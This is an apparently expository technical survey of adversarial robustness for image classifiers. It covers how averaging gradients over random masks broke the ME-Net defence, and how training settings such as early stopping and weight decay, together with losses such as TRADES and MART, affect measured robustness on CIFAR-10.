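In the setting with the highest reported robustness, ME-Net keeps each pixel with a probability between 40% and 60%. For ordinary training, Yang and colleagues made ten masked versions of every picture, each with a different probability from that range, rebuilt them and trained a ResNet-18 on the results. To classify a new picture, ME-Net draws one mask that keeps about half the pixels, rebuilds the picture and passes it to the network.

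The many versions also serve as extra training data. Yang and colleagues cited theoretical work showing that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones, and suggested that masks could supply some of it.

For adversarial training, the attack has to pass through the mask and the reconstruction, so Yang and colleagues used seven steps of PGD with BPDA. Each step masks the current picture with a new mask, reconstructs it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. The step then applies that gradient to the picture as it was before masking, as if the masking and reconstruction had changed nothing.

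### The reported gains

ME-Net appeared highly robust against attackers without access to the network. With ordinary training and masks that kept 80% to 100% of the pixels, it classified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a PGD transfer attack, compared with 64.2% for the base procedure. It also scored 93.0% under SPSA and 87.4% under Boundary Attack, a black-box search that uses only the predicted class.

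The white-box results were closer. The table covers adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255. ME-Net was attacked with PGD and BPDA, and the other networks with PGD alone.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 79.4% | 47.2% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
| With ME-Net, keeping 80–100% of pixels | 85.5% | 57.4% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
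| With ME-Net, keeping 60–80% | 84.8% | 62.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| With ME-Net, keeping 40–60% | 84.0% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 52.8% |

In the main comparison, robust accuracy was 52.8% against 45.0%, a gain of 7.8 points, and clean accuracy was also higher. On a wider network the gain was 8.3 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy under a 1,000-step attack rose from 47.1% to 69.4%, while on MNIST it fell slightly, from 91.6% to 91.0%. Yang and colleagues linked the large gain on SVHN to the very low rank of its images.

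The 45.0% baseline is low. Plain adversarial training of the same type of network reached 48.5% in tests by Pang and colleagues, even under AutoAttack. The reported gain shrinks to about 4 points against that figure.

In the table, adversarial training alone lost 2.2 points when the attack was lengthened from 7 to 1,000 steps, while the best version of ME-Net lost 15.4. ME-Net lost more when its masks deleted more pixels. Deleting more pixels may remove more of the perturbation, but it also makes the gradient vary more from one mask to the next, so the higher scores could reflect a less effective attack.

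Yang and colleagues tested for this with two adaptive attacks. The first computes a perturbation for the rebuilt picture and applies it to the original, and the second restricts the perturbation to the picture's main low-rank layers. Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 41.5% accuracy under the first attack and 64.9% under the second. With adversarial training, it kept 62.5% and 74.7%. All four figures are higher than under plain BPDA, so these attacks were weaker than the one they were meant to improve on and provide no further evidence about ME-Net's robustness.

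Random restarts lowered accuracy more. Yang and colleagues ran 100-step attacks from 50 starting points and counted a picture as robust only if every run failed. With small steps, this reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 44.8% and the base procedure's to 41.7%, leaving ME-Net 3.1 points ahead. They reported this result in an appendix and kept the single-run comparison in the main text. The rule is somewhat harsh on a randomised defence, since one unlucky mask in 50 attempts counts as a failure.

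Readers at the time had reason to take the result seriously. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, published later in 2019, called BPDA an appropriate test because ME-Net's reconstruction step has no useful gradient, but the test left out the random masks.

### Averaging over 40 masks

Tramèr and colleagues chose ME-Net for their 2020 retests because earlier defences with similar random processing had failed, but ME-Net had appeared robust in a fairly thorough evaluation. They objected that no attack in that evaluation averaged over the random masks at each step. SPSA and Boundary Attack also perform poorly against randomised defences, so ME-Net's high scores against them were weak evidence of robustness.

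Their own attack combined BPDA with EOT. At each step it drew 40 masks, computed a gradient for each, and moved in the direction of the average. They used code and USVT models that Yang and colleagues had shared, and later trained a nuclear-norm model themselves.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | One mask per step | Average over 40 masks |
|---|---|---|
| USVT, ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
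| Nuclear norm, ordinary training | 40.8% | 13% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, adversarial training | 52.8% | not tested |

The two nuclear-norm figures in the middle column come from the original paper, and Tramèr and colleagues measured the rest. Adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40%. ME-Net therefore went from leading the base procedure by several points to trailing it by at least 8.

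A simple model shows why averaging gradients over masks worked when 1,000 steps had not. If the gradient at one pixel is normally distributed across masks, with a standard deviation ten times its mean, the gradient from a single mask has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging over 40 masks divides the standard deviation by √40, or about 6.3, so the average has the right sign 74% of the time.

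With steps of 2 and a budget of 8, the pixel moves among nine positions, from 8 below its original value to 8 above. With single masks, it moves back and forth, and its long-run average position is only 26% of the way to the most harmful edge. Averaging over 40 masks raises this to 86%. Running the attack longer doesn't change either figure, because a pixel that reaches the edge by chance soon moves away again. Restarting doesn't change them either, though it gives the attacker more chances to get lucky.

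Randomness alone does not usually protect a network this well. According to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, most defences that randomly transform the input have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD. ME-Net's masks delete about half the image, which disturbs the gradient a lot.

The random masks disturb the predictions too. When Tramèr and colleagues classified the same picture several times, they found a non-negligible chance that a bad mask would cause an error. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, warned that evaluations based on a few random draws can mistake such errors for successful attacks, and proposed judging a randomised defence by its average output over many draws. Such errors are unlikely to explain much of the fall from 50% to 32%. When Yang and colleagues decided each prediction by a vote over ten masks, accuracy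 under the 1,000-step attack rose only from 52.8% to 54.2%. But nobody has reported results for voting under the averaged attack.

Hill and colleagues used the lower figure, listing ME-Net with 94% clean accuracy and 15% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. These two numbers probably come from different versions of ME-Net. In the original experiments, only masks that kept at least 80% of the pixels gave about 94% clean accuracy, and that version's accuracy had already fallen to 23.5% under a 100-step attack without averaging. The version that kept 40% to 60% of the pixels had 89.2% clean accuracy.

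### A training attack too weak for the defence

Adding ME-Net to adversarial training lowered robustness from more than 40% to 32%, whereas a useless addition would have left it unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find anything close to the worst case for this defence.

The figures from Yang and colleagues fit this account. Their training attack took seven steps, with one mask per step. An attack of that strength left the finished USVT model with 67.3% accuracy, more than twice the 32% left by the averaged attack. With adversarial training alone, accuracy was 47.2% under a seven-step attack and 45.0% under a thousand-step attack, so the training examples were nearly as hard as those in the final test. The ME-Net model learned to resist training examples that were much milder than those in its final test.

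Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way a year earlier, as Yang and colleagues knew. In their own test, 1,000 attack steps reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy to 12.3%. They wrote that many combinations of preprocessing and adversarial training do worse than adversarial training alone. They presented ME-Net as an exception because its preprocessing already withstood BPDA, but it no longer did once the attack averaged over the masks.

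Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training, including ME-Net, were weaker than adversarial training alone. In their overview, they link three of the thirteen defences to this problem: ME-Net, k-Winners-Take-All, and a scheme that trains a separate detector for each class. Adding a defence to adversarial training does not always weaken it. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, left an adversarially trained network at 43.9%, about the same as its 42.5% without the blending.

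If the explanation is right, a stronger training attack should repair ME-Net. An attack that averages over 40 masks in each of seven steps would take 280 gradient computations per batch instead of seven, plus a reconstruction for every mask. Tramèr and colleagues did not try this, so ME-Net with a suitable training attack might still equal or even beat the base procedure.

Work on a different kind of preprocessing suggests that better training examples may not be enough. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) examined networks trained to clean an image before classification. These networks can make the classifier less robust to white-box attacks. Changing the adversarial examples used in training reduced this effect but did not remove it. One suspected cause of the effect was that an attacker can fool the cleaning network itself.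 ME-Net's reconstruction has no trained weights to exploit in this way, so the result may not apply to it.

### What remained without adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues did not retest the adversarially trained nuclear-norm model, which had produced the 52.8%. They could not obtain a trained copy, and training one would have taken about ten years of processor time because each reconstruction takes about a second. There is still good reason to doubt the figure. Under BPDA alone, the adversarially trained nuclear-norm and USVT models scored similarly, at 52.8% and 51.9%. With ordinary training, the averaged attack reduced the two methods to 13% and 15%. The retest also covered only CIFAR-10, so the larger gain on SVHN has been neither confirmed nor refuted, although it was measured with the same kind of attack.

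One result favoured ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues took the ordinarily trained USVT model, removed the masking and reconstruction, and attacked the bare ResNet-18. They could not get its accuracy below 10%. Random guessing among ten classes would score the same, but an attacker can normally push an undefended network to 0% by searching for a change to each image that causes an error. The network's gradients also showed recognisable shapes, as those of adversarially trained networks do. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made its features somewhat more robust, much as Yang and colleagues had supposed.

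The 10% is an upper bound, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a better attack could lower it. Even if accurate, it is about a quarter of what adversarial training achieves. The complete defence kept 15%, so masking at prediction time added at most 5 points to the measured figure, and some of that gain may reflect the difficulty of attacking a randomised system.

It is also doubtful that matrix estimation accounts for ME-Net's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the output of the USVT step was roughly identical to the masked picture, gaps included, as it would be if the threshold were too low to discard anything. Yet the model that used USVT scored about the same as the nuclear-norm model, so the robustness may come from randomly deleting pixels. Training a network on masked pictures without any reconstruction would settle the question, but neither paper includes this experiment.

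This finding also exposed a flaw in the retest's attack. BPDA with the identity function assumes that the processed picture resembles the original, but a picture with half its pixels blanked out does not. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried computing the exact gradient through the mask and approximating only the USVT step. This worked slightly worse, so they kept the simpler attack.

### Later low-rank defences

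Researchers report testing two later low-rank reconstruction defences with EOT. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, dropped the random masks. Their method enlarges the picture, fits a low-rank approximation to a shrunken copy, and then refines it at full size with a loss designed to avoid copying the perturbation. The approximation uses tensors, which extend matrices to more than two dimensions.

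On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they report 55.27% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ordinarily trained classifier and 72.85% with an adversarially trained one, which scores 67.73% on its own. If these figures held up, low-rank reconstruction would provide robustness with or without adversarial training.

But the paper does not state whether the attacks passed through the reconstruction, and the running times make it doubtful. Processing one CIFAR-10 picture takes 12.39 seconds. The EOT attack used 200 steps with 20 samples each, so it would have needed 4,000 reconstructions per picture, taking nearly 14 hours. The 512 test pictures would have taken more than nine months on a single graphics processor, unless processing many at once saved most of the time. An attack on the classifier alone would take far less computation, but would show only that reconstruction disrupts perturbations that don't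 account for it. ME-Net also passed that kind of test easily, with about 80% accuracy.

AutoAttack does not resolve the doubt, because *RobustBench* excludes defences that run an optimisation loop at prediction time. The 72.85% is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 2 points on 512 pictures. The 67.73% cannot come from the same 512 pictures, because no whole number of correct answers out of 512 gives that percentage.

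Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) combined a low-rank step with a diffusion model, a generative network that adds noise to a picture and then removes it, in *LoRID*. Their white-box attack passed through the diffusion model, with 20 EOT samples, and left 59.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they switched off the low-rank step for those runs.

They tested the low-rank step only against attackers who did not know about the purification. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 88.12% with the step and 88.39% without. At 32/255, four times the usual budget, it was 78.04% with the step and 69.87% without, though the diffusion settings also differed between the two versions.

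## Controlled comparisons of training settings, 2020 to 2021

Several of the gains in the preceding sections came from comparisons with a weak baseline. The groups that tested ME-Net and the feature modules measured only 44% or 45% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18, although others got more than 48% under AutoAttack. In 2020, four groups of researchers looked for the source of such differences in when training stops, how strong the test attack is, and training settings that papers rarely discuss.

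### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images when they train for longer, which ordinary classifiers seldom do. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network classified 56.8% of the test images correctly under ten-step PGD. From then on, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, to 48.6% by the end.

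This loss of 8.2 points is larger than the 7.8 points ME-Net's designers claimed for it. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same epochs, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have seen no problem.

In robust overfitting, the network still resists PGD on its training images but becomes less robust on new ones. This differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, where a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images.

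Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets. Between the best epoch and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. When they continued training a publicly released ImageNet model, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, with large swings between epochs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found milder overfitting on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255 than with larger budgets. Much more training data largely prevents robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best epoch came at about 87 of 400 without extra images, but at the end of training with 20 million generated ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training.

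### What early stopping matched

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals during training and keeping the saved version, or checkpoint, with the highest robust accuracy on images outside the training set. Rice and colleagues compared early-stopped plain adversarial training with TRADES, a modified loss from 2019 that many researchers regarded as a substantial advance. On the same type of network and under the same 20-step PGD attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES.

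TRADES had relied on early stopping, with training ended one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Mądry and colleagues had not used early stopping, so earlier comparisons with their results had favoured TRADES.

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent improvements on adversarial training. They cited TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and ME-Net, but of these they ran only TRADES. Later figures largely support their conclusion for ME-Net. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with early stopping and no refinement, and it kept 52.45% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD. ME-Net's designers had claimed 52.8% under an attack of the same length, so this better baseline would have cut their lead from 7.8 points to about 0.35, even before anyone broke the defence.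 There is no such evidence for feature denoising, because its 3-point gain was on ImageNet at a much larger budget and none of the four groups trained a network with denoising blocks.

Other remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping. On a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues tried penalising large weights in two ways, blanking out a patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. Networks trained with these remedies finished with between 44.8% and 51.2% robust accuracy, compared with 53.1% for early stopping alone. Combining a remedy with early stopping gave 53.7% at best. Only additional unlabelled images brought a clear improvement.

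### The AutoAttack retest

Rice and colleagues measured robustness with PGD, which can overstate it. When Croce and Hein retested published models with AutoAttack, almost all lost some accuracy, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the kind of defense. The table lists some of their CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Method | Claimed | Under AutoAttack |
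|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Plain adversarial training with early stopping | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Single-step training from a random start | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| New classification loss, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% |
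| New classification loss, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 40.8% | 18.2% |

Plain adversarial training and its close relatives lost about 3 to 5 points. Of the 13 models without random components that lost more than 10 points, five came from methods that changed how adversarial examples are generated during training, including feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training. All five had reported robust accuracy of at least 57% but fell below the 44.04% of the original model from Mądry and colleagues. Their clean accuracy was unusually high, at 90% to 93%, compared with 87% for the original. Networks trained on weaker attacks often have high clean accuracy and low robustness.

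The new classification loss is one of the few refinements Croce and Hein tested both with and without adversarial training. It added no visible robustness in either case. The ordinarily trained version fell to zero, and the adversarially trained one scored slightly below the original model. The ME-Net results, from an attack that averaged 20 gradients at each step, broadly agree with the retest by Tramèr and colleagues.

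The AutoAttack retest applied the same attack to every model, but the models differed in their networks and training settings. For example, the early-stopped model scored 0.34 points higher than TRADES, but it used a network twice as wide. The retest can therefore show that a claimed figure is too high, but not whether a refinement caused the robustness that remains.

### Twenty-one methods and their settings

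Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 from their papers and code. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size from 32 to 256. Only two methods used early stopping. Four methods set weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to 0.0001, nine set it to 0.0002 and eight to 0.0005.

To measure how much this matters, they trained WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training and varied only the weight decay.

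| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Pang and colleagues found that networks trained with the strongest weight decay were 7.2 points more accurate under PGD and 5.8 points under AutoAttack than those trained with the weakest, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Networks with weaker weight decay learned faster at first but overfitted sooner. Those networks were still less robust when their learning rate was cut earlier, before overfitting began, so overfitting explains only part of the gap.

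The researchers also compared the settings in the TRADES code with those of Rice and colleagues. The two differed in weight decay (0.0002 against 0.0005), in how PGD chose its random starting point, and in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features by their mean and variance. While making adversarial examples, the TRADES code used a running average of these statistics, whereas Rice and colleagues used those of the current batch. Together, such differences can change robust accuracy by about 5 points. Weight decay seems to account for most of this, since raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 alone increased accuracy under PGD by 4.5 points. Switching the batch normalisation mode changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points across six networks, though the running average raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

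Settings can also interact. With a batch size of 512 instead of 128, the WideResNet's accuracy under PGD dropped from 56.60% to 50.17%. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size raised it to 55.49%.

### Label smoothing, warm-up and weaker training attacks

Other settings mattered much less. When Pang and colleagues added label smoothing (softer target labels) to adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.51% to at most 49.24% on a ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to at most 53.00% on the WideResNet.

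Even this small gain from label smoothing is uncertain. At the smoothing strength that gave 49.24%, the ResNet-18 gained only 0.3 points under 1,000 steps of PGD with the C&W loss and 0.1 under SPSA. Pang and colleagues advise careful testing because label smoothing can mask gradients.

Warm-up, which raises either the learning rate or the perturbation budget from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs, did not improve robustness. Pang and colleagues tried six versions on each of two networks, and all twelve scored 0.03 to 0.49 points below the baseline under AutoAttack.

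Another popular change stops the training attack early, once it has fooled the network, instead of always running all the PGD steps. (This is separate from stopping the training itself early.) On the WideResNet, one version raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81% and lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 56.60% to 56.41%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.19% to 49.81%. A paper that left out the AutoAttack result could present the change as a clear improvement. Every version lowered AutoAttack accuracy on both networks, by 1.9 to 2.8 points.

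### One change at a time from a repeated baseline

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, ran a similar study with more safeguards. They trained their CIFAR-10 baseline, a WideResNet-28-10, ten times to measure the variation between runs. For each of the other settings, they trained two networks, kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images, and tested it on the full test set with a mixture of strong attacks, including both versions of Auto-PGD.

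| Single change to the baseline | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.80% ± 0.23 |
| No weight decay | 45.74% |
| Learning rate that falls smoothly (cosine schedule) | 47.49% |
| 2 attack steps in training instead of 10 | 47.75% |
| 16 attack steps in training | 51.31% |
| 400 epochs instead of 200 | 50.16% |
| Batch size of 512 instead of 128 | 51.68% |
| SiLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU | 51.40% |
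| Label smoothing, five strengths | 50.26% to 51.25% |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | 51.81% |

Three of the changes lower the score by 3 to 5 points each, while none of the helpful ones in the table raises it by much more than 1. This makes sense, because the baseline's settings came from years of trial and error. A baseline with carelessly chosen settings can therefore create a false gain larger than most real ones. Keeping the better of two networks also adds a bias of up to about 0.13 points if runs vary as much as the baseline's do.

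Gowal and colleagues found no consistent trend for label smoothing. Strengths of 0.02 and 0.2 scored above the baseline, while 0.01 and 0.1 scored below it. The small gain that Pang and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their setup.

Gowal and colleagues also switched the training attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Accuracy rose from 53.87% to 54.72% under a 40-step PGD attack with the margin loss, but fell from 50.80% to 48.79% under the stronger attacks. Ranking the two training attacks by the weaker test would have put them in the wrong order, as happened when Pang and colleagues stopped the training attack early.

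### Conditions of a fair test

A fair test requires tuning the base procedure as carefully as the refinement. Using identical settings isn't always enough, because methods can need different values. Pang and colleagues found that some activation functions performed much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005, the best value for the usual ReLU, and needed a value ten times smaller. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) implements more than twenty fast adversarial training methods in one codebase, with the same networks and standard training settings. In *SORA* (2026), also on fast adversarial training, the researchers spent at least as much time tuning many of the competing methods as tuning their own, and kept their own settings fixed across datasets.

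Comparisons should also give the baseline and the refinement equal computation. Training with 16 attack steps instead of 10 takes roughly 55% more gradient computations per batch, and in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues it raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points. A refinement that slows training by that much should gain more than 0.5 points to be worth using. The baseline's extra computation should not go to more epochs, because doubling their number lowered its accuracy, and comparing a refinement with that weaker baseline would exaggerate its benefit.

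Both methods also need the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and that rule should not use the test images. Rice and colleagues did use the test images in their comparison with TRADES, but then checked how much this mattered. They set aside 1,000 training images and chose the checkpoint that did best on those. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% when they chose by test accuracy. The 0.2-point bias is small compared with the 8 points that can be lost to robust overfitting, but it matters when the claimed gain from a refinement is half a point.

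Repeated runs show whether a claimed improvement in robustness exceeds the random variation in training. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.23 points between runs, as Gowal and colleagues' baseline did, the difference between single runs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the margin to about 0.3 points.

Finally, the test needs an attack that suits the refinement. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum, but their own results suggest it may not suffice. The feature module k-Winners-Take-All had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when they gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts. Training settings can also affect how well an attack works. According to the literature review in *Auto-ART* (2026), one group found that even TRADES masks gradients at certain batch sizes,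 learning rates and penalty strengths.

### When poor settings hide a gain

Poor settings may also hide a real gain from a refinement, as Pang and colleagues pointed out. Their results for TRADES support this. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10, with the same batch normalisation mode throughout.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
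| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES beats the base procedure by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. But TRADES trails by 1.3 points when each method uses the value from its own code (0.0002 for TRADES and 0.0005 for the base procedure of Rice and colleagues). This mismatch probably affected the comparison by Rice and colleagues, who took the TRADES result from its designers and trained the base procedure with their own settings. Their finding that early stopping matters still holds, but they had not shown that TRADES adds nothing.

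Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for both TRADES and the base procedure. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, 1.1 points above the average of their ten baseline runs. Raising the base procedure's perturbation budget during training to 9.6/255 brought it to 51.81%, nearly closing the gap. When they also tuned the budget for TRADES, it reached 52.80% at 8.8/255, again about a point ahead.

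## Changes to the loss and to the weights, 2019 to 2026

TRADES was one of the few refinements still ahead of the base procedure, by one to two points, when both used the same training settings. TRADES and MART, which followed a year later, change only the training loss. Adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging change how training arrives at the network's weights, so they can work with either loss. None of these methods needs much extra computation, and researchers have tested most of them under AutoAttack on the same network.

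### Two kinds of error

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. Either it misclassifies the clean image already, or it classifies the clean image correctly but an adversarial example exists within the budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, called the share of images in the first group the natural error and the share in the second the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

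robust error = natural error + boundary error.

One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was therefore 15.08%, its measured robust error 43.39%, and its measured boundary error, the difference between the two, 28.31%. The true boundary error may be higher, since PGD can miss adversarial examples.

Reducing either natural or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with points on a line from 0 to 1, where the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

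Both errors are counts of images, which have no useful gradient, so training needs smooth substitutes. For the natural error, Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images. For the boundary error, they first dropped the condition that the clean prediction is correct and counted every image whose predicted class the attacker can change. This count can only be larger, so it is an upper bound. They then replaced it with a smooth measure of how far the attacker can move the prediction. The result is the TRADES loss:

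L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two lists p and q, it is the sum over classes of pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ), which is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues proved their bound for two classes and extended the method to more classes as a heuristic.

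Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on a clean image and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on its adversarial version, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy on the clean image is 0.22, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.24. With β = 6, a common choice, the total loss is 1.65. Most of it comes from the divergence, which is multiplied by β. The base procedure would use only the cross-entropy on the adversarial image, which is 0.69.

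The weight β controls the trade-off between the two errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 on a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%.

### How TRADES differs from logit pairing

Like TRADES, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains the network to give similar outputs on a clean image and its adversarial version. ALP's recommended form applies a classification loss to both images, whereas TRADES applies it only to the clean one. TRADES therefore resembles the ALP variant that has a classification loss only on clean images. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, that variant kept 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about 1% on Tiny ImageNet.

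ALP penalizes the squared difference between logits, while TRADES penalizes the divergence between predicted probabilities. In the earlier example, the logits were 4, 0 and −2 on the clean image and 2, 1 and −1 on the adversarial one. Halving every logit cuts ALP's penalty by 75% without changing any prediction, but it cuts the divergence only from 0.27 to 0.20, or about 25%, so TRADES rewards shrinking the logits much less in this case.

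The two methods also choose perturbations differently. ALP's attack raises the classification loss, and its designers aimed it at a chosen wrong class. The TRADES attack tries to maximise the divergence, which is the penalty that training then reduces. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD would have no direction to follow from there. The attack therefore starts by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the image.

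Later experiments suggest that the gain does not come from this matched attack. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) compared several losses for generating training examples and found the divergence less effective than cross-entropy or the C&W loss. The designers of MART also saw no benefit when they switched their attack from cross-entropy to the divergence. Neither test used TRADES's training loss, so the result could differ for TRADES.

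### What TRADES gains

Zhang and colleagues reported that their model scored 9.6 points higher under PGD than the original model from Mądry and colleagues. A team using their method also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions, though that contest compared whole systems rather than training methods alone.

Pang and colleagues trained both methods with the same settings and early stopping, and TRADES led by only 1.6 points under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10. It lowered clean accuracy from 86.07% to 84.04%. On WideResNet-34-20, which has the same depth and twice the width, its lead was 1.0 points (54.22% against 53.26%), and its clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower.

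With ten attack steps, TRADES takes about 9% more computation than the base procedure. The base procedure computes eleven gradients per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weights. TRADES also trains on the clean images, which adds roughly one more gradient.

### MART and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack

TRADES treats all training images alike, even those that the network misclassifies before any attack. For these images, the penalty pushes the network to keep a wrong prediction stable. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) studied how much these images affect robustness in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*.

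In "Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples", a small network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 13% of the clean training images. The researchers compared these images with an equally large set of correctly classified ones by retraining the network several times, changing the treatment of one set at a time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy sharply, while doing the same to the other set had little effect. Attacking the misclassified images with single-step FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference. Adding a divergence penalty improved robustness for both sets, but more when applied to the misclassified images.

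Their method, misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), therefore gives these images a larger penalty:

BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here x′ is the adversarial image, made with ordinary PGD, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. When that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty's weight rises from 0.2λ to 0.8λ. Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds −ln(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class) to the usual loss. In the three-class example, this raises the loss on the adversarial image from 0.69 to 1.20.

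On a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues reported 55.57% accuracy under 20-step PGD for MART, 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for plain adversarial training. To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, and it did not lower accuracy further than PGD did.

AutoAttack reversed the ranking. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, list these results for WideResNet-34-10:

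| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 54.19% | 61.40% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 54.20% | 61.10% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% | 58.90% | 51.10% |

MART leads plain adversarial training by 2.5 points under PGD but trails it by 1.5 under AutoAttack. Its accuracy drops by 7.5 points between the two attacks, compared with about 3.5 for the other methods. The earlier SPSA results also suggest that PGD was unusually ineffective against MART. SPSA is usually weaker than PGD, and it left the other two networks with about 5 points more accuracy than PGD did, but for MART the difference was only 0.3 points.

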